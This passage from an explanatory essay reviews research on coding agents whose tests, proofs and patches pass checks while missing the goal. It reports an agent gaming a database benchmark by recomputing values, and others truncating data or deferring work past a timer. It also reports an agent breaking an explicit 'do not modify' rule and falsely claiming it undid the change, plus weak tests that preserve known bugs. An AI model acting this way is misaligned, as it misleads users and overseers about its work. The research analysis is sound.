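| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% | 52% → 21% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% | 52% → 28% |

Copying explains the results for Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 well. When one of their checks rejected the reference, these agents usually decided the check was wrong, and many of their final checks accepted the fault. Some of Opus 5's checks accepted the faulty program and rejected the correct one.

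Sol and DeepSeek usually blamed the program instead, and they detected nearly as many faults as before, but they rejected the correct version much more often. This is likely because an overly strict check fails on a correct reference, which shows the agent that the check needs loosening. When the reference is faulty, the agent can mistake the same failure for a real fault. These two agents may have relied on the reference to correct their checks without exactly copying it.

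Related work also suggests that seeing the code affects what results the tests expect. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) planted faults in past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8 to 17 percent of the tests required the faulty behaviour, so they would fail once someone fixed it. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent revealed the fault. In one SciPy example, the fault made a function raise an error when called with its default settings, and the generated test required that error. But much of this comes from the set-up, which had the model revise each test until it passed on the faulty code. Haiku 4.5 is also a small, older model.

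In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) had language models write test oracles from requirements alone. The models could not see the code, so they could not copy from it, and their oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test.

### Too few inputs or the wrong check

The two benchmark papers seem to differ on what goes wrong. Egashira and colleagues blame small suites that leave out important combinations of inputs. Zhong and colleagues blame the checks more than the inputs. To test this, they took faults an agent had missed and replaced its inputs with ones known to expose the fault, leaving its check unchanged. If poor inputs were the whole problem, the check should then have caught the fault. With the new inputs, the checks caught only about a quarter of the missed faults for Opus 5 and DeepSeek, about half for GLM-5.3,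 and about two thirds for Sol. When false alarms are also counted as failures, poor inputs account for at most 33 to 42 percent of failures, depending on the agent.

A task from seaborn, a library for drawing charts, shows why better test inputs may not help. A method must return a copy of a chart and leave the original unchanged. The faulty version returns a copy but also alters the original. If a test checks only whether the result is a new object, the faulty version will pass on every possible input.

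The diagnoses differ largely because the tasks differ. TestSuiteBench asks for tests of a whole application, so an agent can easily overlook a requirement or a combination of options, and it has no program to copy. SpecGuardBench gives the agent one requirement at a time, so coverage is mostly not a problem, but the agent must still state exactly what the requirement demands. TestSuiteBench is also less able to reveal overly strict tests, because it judges validity against only one correct program, and a test that requires an incidental detail of that program counts as valid. An agent that tests a whole application and can see its source code could both miss requirements and write overly strict tests.

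### Stopping at the first bug

A property-based test needs a good rule and a good generator of inputs. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents can supply both. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, across 100 problems, and chose bugs that ordinary random inputs seldom trigger. The libraries' documentation served as the specification. They counted a bug as found if a test failed on the faulty library and passed once that bug was fixed.

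The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4 percent of the bugs when the prompt told it to use Hypothesis, a property-based testing library, and to cover everything in the documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2 percent with that prompt but only 39.3 percent with an open-ended prompt that asked for a failing test. With the open-ended prompt, it found at least one bug in 97 percent of problems but every bug in only 12 percent, because it generally stopped after the first. The prompt's closing notes mentioned that there might be more than one bug and asked the agent to cover as many as possible. Opus 4.8 produced a failing test, which it could check by running it, but neglected the request to cover more bugs, which it couldn't check that way. This resembles the behaviour the Hacker News commenter described, although the main instruction asked for "a test" in the singular.

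The longer prompt named a technique and also set a different goal, so that improvement doesn't necessarily conflict with Luu's finding that naming a technique brought no clear benefit. A shortened version that kept only Hypothesis and the instruction to cover the specification did just as well for Opus 4.8, at 80.8 percent. Opus's problem had been stopping early, so the instruction about coverage probably accounted for most of the improvement, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of Hypothesis. The full prompt didn't help every model, since Grok 4.1 Fast found 8 percentage points fewer bugs with it.

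The agents' remaining misses often came from the generator. Jing and colleagues classified a sample of failures under the full prompt, and in 31 percent of them the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that trigger the bug. One test discarded every pair of equal values, although the bug appeared only for equal values. In another 31 percent, the generator's range of values was wrong. Under the open prompt, the most common failure was a wrong expected answer, so this benchmark supports both diagnoses.

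Agents can do useful work with property-based testing on real software. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave an agent detailed instructions for the technique and ran it on ten established programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated other people's. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected three, and had not yet answered the rest. About 78 percent of the agent's tests checked a property that the documentation states. Nobody knows how many bugs the tests missed, so the result is compatible with low mutation scores.

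### Mocks, and the comparison with people

A test can also pass without testing the part that matters if the agent replaces that part with a mock, a stand-in for a real component such as a database or web service. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but they may not behave like the real component. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million code changes made in 2025. Among changes that touched tests, 36 percent of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the others. This is only weak evidence that agents overuse mocks, because the study identified mocks by their names in the code and did not measure whether the tests missed faults. Agents may also have worked on code that needed more mocks.

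The low scores on these benchmarks also don't show that agents test worse than people, because neither TestSuiteBench nor SpecGuardBench has human participants. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 projects and had Claude Code, Codex and Cursor write new ones with access to the source code. On average, all three agents' tests caught more mutants than the human tests. The lead was smaller on larger projects, and on projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines Codex only matched the human tests.

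Much of the advantage came from the number of tests. Claude Code wrote more than seven times as many as people had, but each covered 2.2 lines of the program on average, compared with 8.5 for a human-written test. In a subset of 50 C++ projects, the human tests caught about 56 percent of the mutants, which were mechanical edits such as swapping a plus for a minus. That figure isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 55.5 percent on TestSuiteBench, but it suggests that ordinary human test suites miss many faults too.

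Pasternak and colleagues also read the records of 675 Codex runs. In 56 percent of them, the agent never tried to measure which parts of the program its tests had executed. It ran the tests and repaired them until they passed, without learning anything about the code they had not reached. In 11 percent, it kept a test with a faulty oracle. In some of these runs, the agent had recognized that the program's behaviour was wrong but still wrote a test that preserved it. Programmers sometimes do this on purpose, to detect any later change in behaviour. But unless the test is labelled that way, the next person to read it will mistake the fault for a requirement.

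## What can a machine-checked proof leave unproved?

Because a proof can cover all inputs and not just the ones someone tests, it could catch the ast-grep mutant that ignores a second file, even if nobody thought of trying two files. But someone must first have stated that the program handles several files, and a verifier cannot determine whether anyone wanted the property it checks.

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proof writing suits language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so a model's made-up nonsense does little harm. Kleppmann also expects that, as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part will become defining the right specification.

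Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, illustrate the difficulty with a function that should return the largest number in a list. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer can give a Dafny function a precondition, which its callers must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the function must guarantee in return. Suppose the specification defines a correct answer as

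result ≥ 0

A function that always returns 0 satisfies this. Given `[5, 3, 7]`, it returns 0 instead of 7, and Dafny accepts it. A better postcondition for a non-empty list has two parts:

result is in the list ∧ every number in the list ≤ result

Either part alone would accept a wrong program, since the left-hand part allows the answer 3 and the right-hand part allows 1,000. If the list may contain negative numbers, the weak version also rejects correct programs. The right answer for `[-5, -3]` is −3, which breaks the rule that the result can't be negative. An agent working from this specification could verify the function that always returns 0 but not a correct one.

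This proof is nearly worthless, but it isn't quite vacuous, because it rules out functions that return negative numbers. A proof can be vacuous because it only repeats its own assumptions, as in some of Luu's Verus runs. It can also be vacuous because the precondition describes an input that cannot exist, so the function never has to do anything. Dafny also has settings that make it accept a statement without checking it or skip a proof altogether.

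### Verified programs with no stated result

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Vempaty and colleagues split the term into three questions:

- Did the verifier accept the proof?
- Does the proof refer to the specification?
- Does the specification match the requirement?

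They answer the middle question with a simple automatic check that the function has a postcondition naming something defined in a separate specification file. The function that always returns 0 passes if its postcondition names the weak definition above, so the check cannot replace the last question.

Vempaty and colleagues applied the check to a system that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula proposed in 2025. In that system, a model writes a Dafny program and a tool translates it into Python. Vempaty's team rebuilt the system with Claude Opus 4.7 and generated ten programs for each problem in three sets of short coding exercises.

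| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition names part of the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The gap between 99.1 and 1.9 percent is weak evidence of what Opus 4.7 would do if asked to prove its answers right, because the prompt included no request for a postcondition. The example in the prompt had no postcondition either. It listed expected outputs, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs, and Opus 4.7 largely copied that form. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of the acceptance rate as a measure, not the system itself.

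A missing reference doesn't prove that a postcondition is empty either. A postcondition written directly into the function, such as "the result is twice the input", would fail the check even if it states everything that matters, while a named definition that accepts every answer would pass.

The row for any postcondition is therefore more informative. On HumanEval, 94.7 percent of accepted programs had none, so Dafny proved that they finish and avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list, but proved nothing general about their answers. Many were correct anyway, but acceptance was a poor guide to which ones. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the HumanEval programs, and only 1,270 passed a stricter version of the benchmark's tests, so at least 355 accepted programs failed those tests.

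Vempaty and colleagues' own system, VCG, uses separate agents to write the specification, the program and the proof. Its postconditions are supposed to refer to the specification, but in an early audit about 27 percent of the components that Dafny had accepted failed a check for this. In one example, the specification file properly defined a correct answer, but the postcondition required only a non-negative result, and the program returned 0. This is closer to the pattern the Hacker News commenter described, because the system was designed to prove more. The 27 percent figure is rough, since the researchers say that confirming it would require the original records.

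They then built the check into VCG, so that it marks a component as verified only if the component passes. When they ran this version on two sets of Rust exercises, 11.5 percent of the fully verified programs in one set (124 of 1,080) and 14.8 percent in the other (229 of 1,545) still failed hidden tests. Such a failure could come from a specification that doesn't match the requirement, but it could also come from a fault in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests.

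Of the 1,316 verified programs in the second set that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also passed all of the benchmark's other checks. These include running the postcondition on right and wrong answers to test whether it distinguishes them. Many correct programs therefore probably had a specification that was too weak or otherwise inaccurate, so a later change could introduce a bug that the specification allows.

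### Who chose the property for 123 libraries?

Agents have also proved things of practical value. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). For comparison, experts needed about twenty person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

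Anthropic and Theorem, not Claude, chose the properties to prove, namely that the libraries' fuzz harnesses never crash. A fuzz harness is a short program that feeds generated bytes to a library, and the libraries' developers had already written these for Google's OSS-Fuzz project. In the process that *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes, a compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor, and adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. Software then generates the theorem that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq checks it. People don't have to read the proof, but they do have to trust the theorem and the model of the computer.

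When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version. An agent could exploit this by rewriting a program to do nothing, so that it cannot crash. The system penalized patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for an audit. Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach.

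Such proofs rule out an important class of security flaws in the code they cover. But a proof that code never crashes establishes the same property that a simple fuzzer tests, for all inputs rather than a sample. Some harnesses require more, for example that decompressing compressed data restores the original. Two functions that return their input unchanged would meet that requirement without compressing anything.

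Claude also proved a stronger kind of property in the same project. OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a proof that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to RFC 1950, the format's specification. Such a proof rules out many programs that never crash but handle the data wrongly.

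### What the proofs assume about the library's users

A fuzz harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, so a proof about the harness covers only that way of using the library. Lim and colleagues use a small made-up library to show what such a proof can miss. The library has functions to open a data stream, read from it and close it. The harness opens a stream, makes one read of up to 64 bytes, and closes it.

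The read function should never return more than is left in the stream, but it mistakenly compares the request with the stream's total length. At the start of the stream, the remaining and total lengths are the same, so a single read is always safe and the proof is valid. Suppose another program requests 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream. After the first read, 24 bytes are left. The second request is still smaller than 64, so the function copies 40 bytes and runs 16 bytes past the end. Programs commonly read data in pieces, and the theorem doesn't cover that use.

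Lim and colleagues examined the harnesses for 29 of the libraries with public proofs and found that, on average, they called 22.1 percent of the functions that a library offers to other programs. The figure was 58 percent for zlib, 30.3 percent for Zstd's library and 6.5 percent for cJSON, which reads a common data format. Even a harness that calls every function may call them in only one order.

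Lim and colleagues propose harnesses in which the input bytes determine which functions are called and in what order, while the harness's own code prevents illegal uses. In the example, such a harness would read twice, and an attempted proof would expose the bug. Agents wrote these harnesses for all 29 libraries by inferring the rules of use from the code and documentation. The harnesses called 89.3 percent of the functions on average, and the researchers' review found no harness that needed rewriting. Fuzzing with the harnesses exposed new bugs, so the gap in the original proofs matters in practice.

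The theorems for the new harnesses remain a challenge for others to prove. They are harder than theorems about a fixed sequence of calls, where the prover can follow each step. A proof for the new harnesses has to cover call sequences of any length, so it needs an invariant, a fact that stays true after every call, such as "the reading position never goes past the end of the stream".

The proofs also assume a single-threaded program, a fixed memory budget and a model of how Linux behaves on RISC-V, according to EconoTimes. Most people run these libraries on other processors, which use different compiled programs that the proofs don't directly cover, though many of the bugs Claude fixed were presumably in the source code that the versions share.

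A proof about a separate model of the software also leaves unproved that the code matches the model, as in Luu's TLA+ runs. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes using AI to model two widely used libraries for Raft, a method that lets several servers agree on the same data. It treats whether the model matches the software as a separate question and introduces trace validation, which checks whether the model allows what the real software did in recorded runs.

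### Do agents do well once someone else has fixed the property?

The 123 libraries suggest that agents prove useful things when someone else decides what to prove. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests this more broadly, using 43 software projects in the language Lean 4 with 2,705 specifications that people reviewed and agents cannot change. One specification, for example, requires that a new bank account have a balance of zero. In one mode, agents write the program and prove that it meets every specification. In the other, they receive a finished program and write only the proofs.

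| Agent | Projects fully solved, program and proofs | Projects fully solved, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5, xhigh | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, xhigh | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5, medium | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, xhigh | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

GPT-5.5 at xhigh proved 87.3 percent of the specifications when it also wrote the programs, but it left at least one specification unproved in 16 projects. The code may have a bug wherever a specification is unproved. The unproved specifications were mostly the hardest ones, whose proofs depend on invariants shared by several parts of the project. The agents had 90 minutes per project, and the two Claude models were often still writing proofs when time ran out. Newer models would probably do better.

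Across all the agents, the failure rate was highest, at 47.1 percent, for specifications that require an output to account for all the relevant inputs, such as the rule that a sorted list must keep every element. If someone fixes the property in advance, the agent can't leave such a rule out, but may still fail to prove it.

A complete set of proofs can still leave out something users care about. In five cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications. They proved all 250 specifications in these cases, compared with 201 when they had to work with the original program. The new programs gave correct results but were less efficient. The specifications allowed this, so the proofs would not have revealed a problem even if speed had mattered most.

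People also make mistakes when they specify the property to be proved. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference program was wrong. During the benchmark's preparation, these proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) found that models mostly kept the right property but couldn't prove it. VeriFast verifies programs that manage memory directly, and it needs many hints about how data is laid out. The researchers gave three models 303 C functions, with the intended behaviour described in one of three ways. The models had to supply whatever VeriFast still needed, and could change the conditions they received.

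| How the researchers described the behaviour | Conditions equivalent to the intended ones or stronger | Functions verified |
|---|---|---|
| In plain language | 83% | 24.6% |
| As formal conditions | 97% | 29.5% |
| As formal conditions with extra detail for the proof | 97% | 39.9% |
| All versions | 92% | 31.4% |

Trivial specifications were therefore not the main problem here. In a sample of failures, 94 percent of the errors came from the models' poor knowledge of this kind of verifier, such as its syntax and its rules for describing memory. The success rates are weak evidence about current agents, because the study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o on a single prompt, with no chance to read VeriFast's error messages and try again.

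The comparison between plain language and formal conditions is still useful because the functions and models were the same, and the main difference was who formalised the property. When the researchers did it, the share of outputs that kept the intended behaviour rose by 14 percentage points, but the share that verified rose by only five, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the share that verified fell slightly. The 14 points are uncertain because the researchers often disagreed about how to classify the plain-language cases. But the result fits Vero: fixing the property helps keep a model working on the right theorem, but much of the difficulty of proving it remains.

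Agents can also do well when they choose the property themselves. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 describe the code of Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of events).

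These prompts were about as brief as Luu's, so a short instruction to use a formal method can produce useful work. But Opus 5.5 is newer than the model in Luu's Zstd experiment, and it was looking for faults in existing code instead of writing a program from scratch. The report also describes only one success, and its author works on the product. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept that the bugs are real but say that such a run doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. An agent can find a bug with one well-chosen property, even if the other properties it states are trivial. To show that the code is correct, it would need to state and prove every property that matters.

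## Do code changes that pass the tests do what was asked?

When agents write their own tests or choose what to prove, they are partly responsible if the check is weak. In repair tasks, someone else usually supplies the check. The agent receives a bug report from a real project and changes the code, and the change counts as a fix if it passes tests written for that bug.

If a patch passes the tests but doesn't do what was requested, the tests were too weak, but the request may also have been unclear. The request was probably unclear if a competent engineer might have made the same change after reading it. Otherwise, the agent more likely lost sight of the goal or lacked the skill to reach it.

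### A flush in the wrong place

Programs usually collect their output in a buffer and send it in batches. Flushing the buffer immediately sends whatever is waiting, so that a message such as "Working..." appears before a slow step begins. In Django, a framework for building websites in Python, commands write through a wrapper around the real output. Calling the wrapper's `flush()` method did not flush the real output, and the task was to fix this.

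In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) gave this bug to two small open models. Devstral Small 2 24B fixed `flush()` so that it passes the call on to the real output. Qwen3-Coder-30B left `flush()` ineffective and instead changed `write()` so that every write flushes the real output.

The official test runs a short command and uses a mock to record whether anything flushed the real output. The table shows how many flushes the mock receives at each step.

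| Step | Devstral's patch | Qwen's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Write "Working..." | 0 | 1 |
| Call `flush()` | 1 | 0 |
| Write "OK" | 0 | 1 |
| Python discards the wrapper | 1 | 0 |
| Did any flush occur? | Yes, so the test passes | Yes, so the test passes |

The test doesn't distinguish the patches because it checks only whether a flush occurred at some point. Gao expected a correct patch to produce one flush but found two. The second apparently occurs because Python flushes this kind of object when discarding it. As a result, Devstral's patch still passes the test if someone deletes the command's `flush()` call, which the test should check.

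Gao added a small check that clears the mock's record after the first write, calls `flush()`, and verifies that a new flush occurs before the call returns. Devstral's patch passes this check, but Qwen's fails.

Qwen's patch also introduced a new bug. Django's original code worked with output objects that accept text but have no flush method. Qwen's patch calls flush after every write, which raises an exception on those objects. Devstral's patch first checks whether the output supports flushing.

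Qwen's patch left `flush()` doing nothing, which an engineer asked to repair the method would hardly do. It may have looked like a reasonable fix because a user waiting for "Working..." would see it in time with either patch. Devstral had the same facts and repaired the method, so an unclear request is a poor explanation. The test was weak and Qwen also missed the goal, but the result doesn't establish whether Qwen misunderstood the request or was only trying to pass the test.

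This example covers only one bug and one distinct patch, because Qwen wrote the same code under both of Gao's conditions. Both models are also far weaker than the leading agents. Across all of Gao's repair tasks, they finished with the required checks passing in only 33 of 118 attempts.

Gao found other patches that passed the selected tests but broke something else. The projects' existing tests could detect some of these. In pytest, a Python testing tool, both models changed a search for warnings to match only the exact category requested, so a search for warnings in general no longer found a `UserWarning`. Running more of pytest's own tests would have exposed this, whereas the flush patch passed every additional official test that Gao selected.

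### Security patches that block one attack

A request to fix a security flaw implies that the patch must close every route to the flaw, including routes the bug report doesn't mention, and that legitimate uses must still work. A test that replays one known attack doesn't check either requirement.

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws in widely used software, including Linux and Chrome. The three researchers worked at 1Password, which sells security software. They chose flaws whose official fixes affected several files, functions or code paths, and that were recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen those fixes in training.

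For each flaw, they combined nine prompts with three ways of working: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, and free exploration. Each model wrote 20 patches per combination, for a total of 6,480. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the agent appeared to look for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the rest:

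| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and left other behaviour intact | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The second row includes patches that rejected valid inputs along with malicious ones. The share of clean fixes fell to 15 percent when prompts included deliberately wrong information about the cause or the fix. It rose only to 31 percent with carefully checked, correct guidance, so misleading instructions don't explain most of the failures.

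More than a third of the patches that counted as fixes were fragile because they blocked a path to the dangerous operation without removing the operation. In Spring AI, a library for building AI applications, an attacker could send input to a component that evaluates expressions and make it run their code. Both models often neutralized selected characters in the input, which may stop the known attack. A correct fix replaces the component with a restricted one. Without that change, a different input may still get through, even though a test that replays the original attack will pass.

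The 53.9 percent doesn't measure how often agents pass a check and miss its purpose, because many of those patches may simply have failed, and agents in the single-attempt mode had no validator to satisfy. The grades are also uncertain because the same two models assigned them, although Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the grades and flagged disagreements for human review. 1Password acknowledges feedback that its constraints may have limited the agents. The company has an interest in the subject, but it has published the patches and its tools so others can check the results.

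A smaller independent study, *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (Gatti, 2026), also found low success rates. Gatti gave five models 20 flaws from Python projects and scored the patches with hidden security tests. GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding in 30 of 60 runs. When it received the full public description of each flaw, it fixed 12 of 20.

In at least 16 of its 30 failed runs, GPT-5.5 never changed the code, often because it used up its 20 turns reading and searching. At most 14 of its 60 runs could therefore have ended with a patch that looked complete but left the flaw in place. The agents had no general access to a command line, which may have held them back.

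One run by the smaller GPT-5.4 mini does fit the pattern. JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, has a defence against malicious websites that make a logged-in user's browser send requests. The defence exempted too many kinds of request. The agent found the right file and removed one exemption, but left in place the one that allowed the attack. Every existing test passed. The agent could create files and run tests, so it could have tried writing a test that reproduced the attack.

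Gatti found that many human maintainers had released security fixes without any tests, and that some of those fixes were insufficient. A competent engineer might well write an incomplete security patch, so such a patch is weaker evidence than Qwen's flush patch that an agent lost track of the task's purpose.

### The database that recomputed its data

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a conference talk by the computer scientist Ion Stoica about an agent that made a database six times faster. The database passed the tests, but it "had stopped storing data". Stoica co-wrote the original account, *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), which confirms the story and adds important details.

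The database was a key-value store, which saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 in a loop that redesigned the store to handle more operations per second. After about 12 rounds without progress, its speed jumped about sixfold. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads values.

The benchmark, YCSB, computes each test value from its key and a small seed. The agent had noticed this, so its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on every read. These values matched what the benchmark had written, so the correctness checks passed.

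In a typical workload from the paper, with 250 million keys and values of 100 bytes each, the values take up 25 GB and the seeds only 4 GB. The seeds fit within an 8 GB memory limit, so the store doesn't have to fetch values from a slower disk. But it could not have returned a photograph or an address that a real user had saved.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a later paper from the same group, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) admit that they had never written down that the store must keep the values it receives. The agent therefore did not exactly drop a stated requirement. They distinguish this omission from a second problem, that the test data were predictable and real data are not. More varied test data would have exposed the trick even if the written requirements had stayed the same.

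It is debatable, though, whether the requirement was omitted. The example specification that Liu and colleagues include requires a read to return the last value written, and a store can do this for arbitrary values only by keeping them in some form. If the agent received that line, it already had the requirement, and the predictable data only hid the violation.

A competent engineer shouldn't need to be told that a database must keep its data. But the agent's explicit objective was speed on a benchmark, and it exploited a pattern it had noticed. This looks more like gaming a measure than losing track of a goal in good faith. Claude Code also found shortcuts on some workloads when it ran without the researchers' extra planning and auditing steps. In one, it truncated values to a fixed size, and in another, it postponed part of the work until the timer had stopped.

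Engineers have done similar things when a benchmark was the goal. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) reports that TPC-D, an older benchmark, became useless after systems were tailored to it, and that most people who publish unofficial results for its successor ignore the rules against such tailoring. The post describes agents that built GenDB-V, a formally verified database engine, and wrote their knowledge of the successor's data generator into it. For example, the code relies on customer *k* being in row *k* − 1. The code checks whether the data follow the expected pattern, so the main problem is that the reported speeds are a poor guide to how fast the engine would run on other data.

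Liu and colleagues also describe a less dramatic failure that fits the Hacker News claim better. They asked for a store with an "8 GB memory budget". The agent gave all 8 GB to the store's index and left none for handling requests, so the program ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the start of the evaluation. An experienced engineer would have left some memory free without being asked. When the researchers added a field for spare memory to the specification, the same agent left about 15 percent free, so it had been able to meet the constraint but had not inferred it. The test was adequate here, since it caught the fault.

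### Would maintainers accept the patches?

A maintainer who reviews a patch can notice problems that no test covers. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares maintainers' reviews with test results. It uses bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that scores patches with a project's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

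The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. Some of their objections to the agents' patches must therefore reflect differences of opinion. METR adjusted for this by dividing each acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted would score 50 percent. After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

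Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't resolve the issue, because it broke other code, or because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A patch with only the last kind of fault may still do exactly what the bug report asked for, so the rejections don't show that half of the patches missed their purpose. An engineer new to the project might also submit verbose or unconventional code, then correct it after a comment from the maintainer, but the agents had only one attempt. METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

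The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. AI Beat (2026) reports results for newer models on FrontierCode, a benchmark of whether patches are fit to merge. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 51.8 percent of a set of 150 tasks and 13.4 percent of the 50 hardest. These overall success rates don't separate patches that passed the tests but failed on other grounds from patches that never worked, so they can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed.

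### When the request states the constraint

Coding agents sometimes do what a request explicitly forbids. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who told Claude Sonnet 4.5, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then reported that it had undone the change when it hadn't.

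The case comes from a collection of 547 safety failures that researchers confirmed among 16,586 reports about AI coding tools. Broken constraints were among the most common types of failure. These reports can't show how often agents break constraints, because people rarely file a report when an agent behaves well. Many also leave out the exact prompt, so it is hard to judge whether the constraint was as clear as the user remembered.

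The configuration file example also fits poorly with the Hacker News claim. The agent broke a rule against changing existing code. It could have checked its compliance with one command, since any version-control tool can list the altered lines. Difficulty of checking therefore can't fully explain why agents miss constraints.

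## Does training on checkable results produce the pattern?

Checks can also shape an agent before it receives any task, because developers use them to train the model. A language model first learns to predict text, including a lot of public code. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a program scores each attempt. This makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in low-scoring ones.

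*The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes how this works for repair tasks. Software takes a bug fix that a real project accepted, separates the change to the program from the accompanying tests, and restores the project to its broken state for the model to repair. A task is usable only if the tests fail on the broken version and pass on the project's own fix. The model's reward depends only on whether its repair passes the tests.

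Suppose two agents each write a correct sorting function. One also writes a property-based test that would detect missing elements, while the other tries `[3, 1, 2]` and stops. Both functions pass the reward tests, so both agents get the same reward, and the better test doesn't directly increase it. Careful testing can still help indirectly if it exposes a bug that would have lost the agent its reward. But if no input in the reward tests repeats a number, a function that drops duplicates also gets full marks, and training reinforces the mistake.

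### A worker with two tasks

Economists have studied a similar problem with employees. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure output well and workers would respond to incentive pay. Part of their explanation is that a bonus for a job's measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this result to AI.

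A small version needs only two kinds of effort. Let *x* be checkable work, such as making the visible tests pass, and let *y* be purposeful work, such as working out which inputs would expose a fault. The check barely registers the second kind:

score = *x* + 0.1*y*

The worker chooses *x* and *y* to make the score minus the cost of effort as large as possible. If both kinds of work draw on the same time and attention, the cost might be

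(*x* + *y*)² ÷ 2

Moving effort from *y* to *x* then raises the score and has no downside for the worker, so the worker sets *y* to 0. This leaves *x* − *x*²/2, which is largest when *x* is 1.

If the two kinds of work don't compete, the cost might instead be

*x*²/2 + *y*²/2

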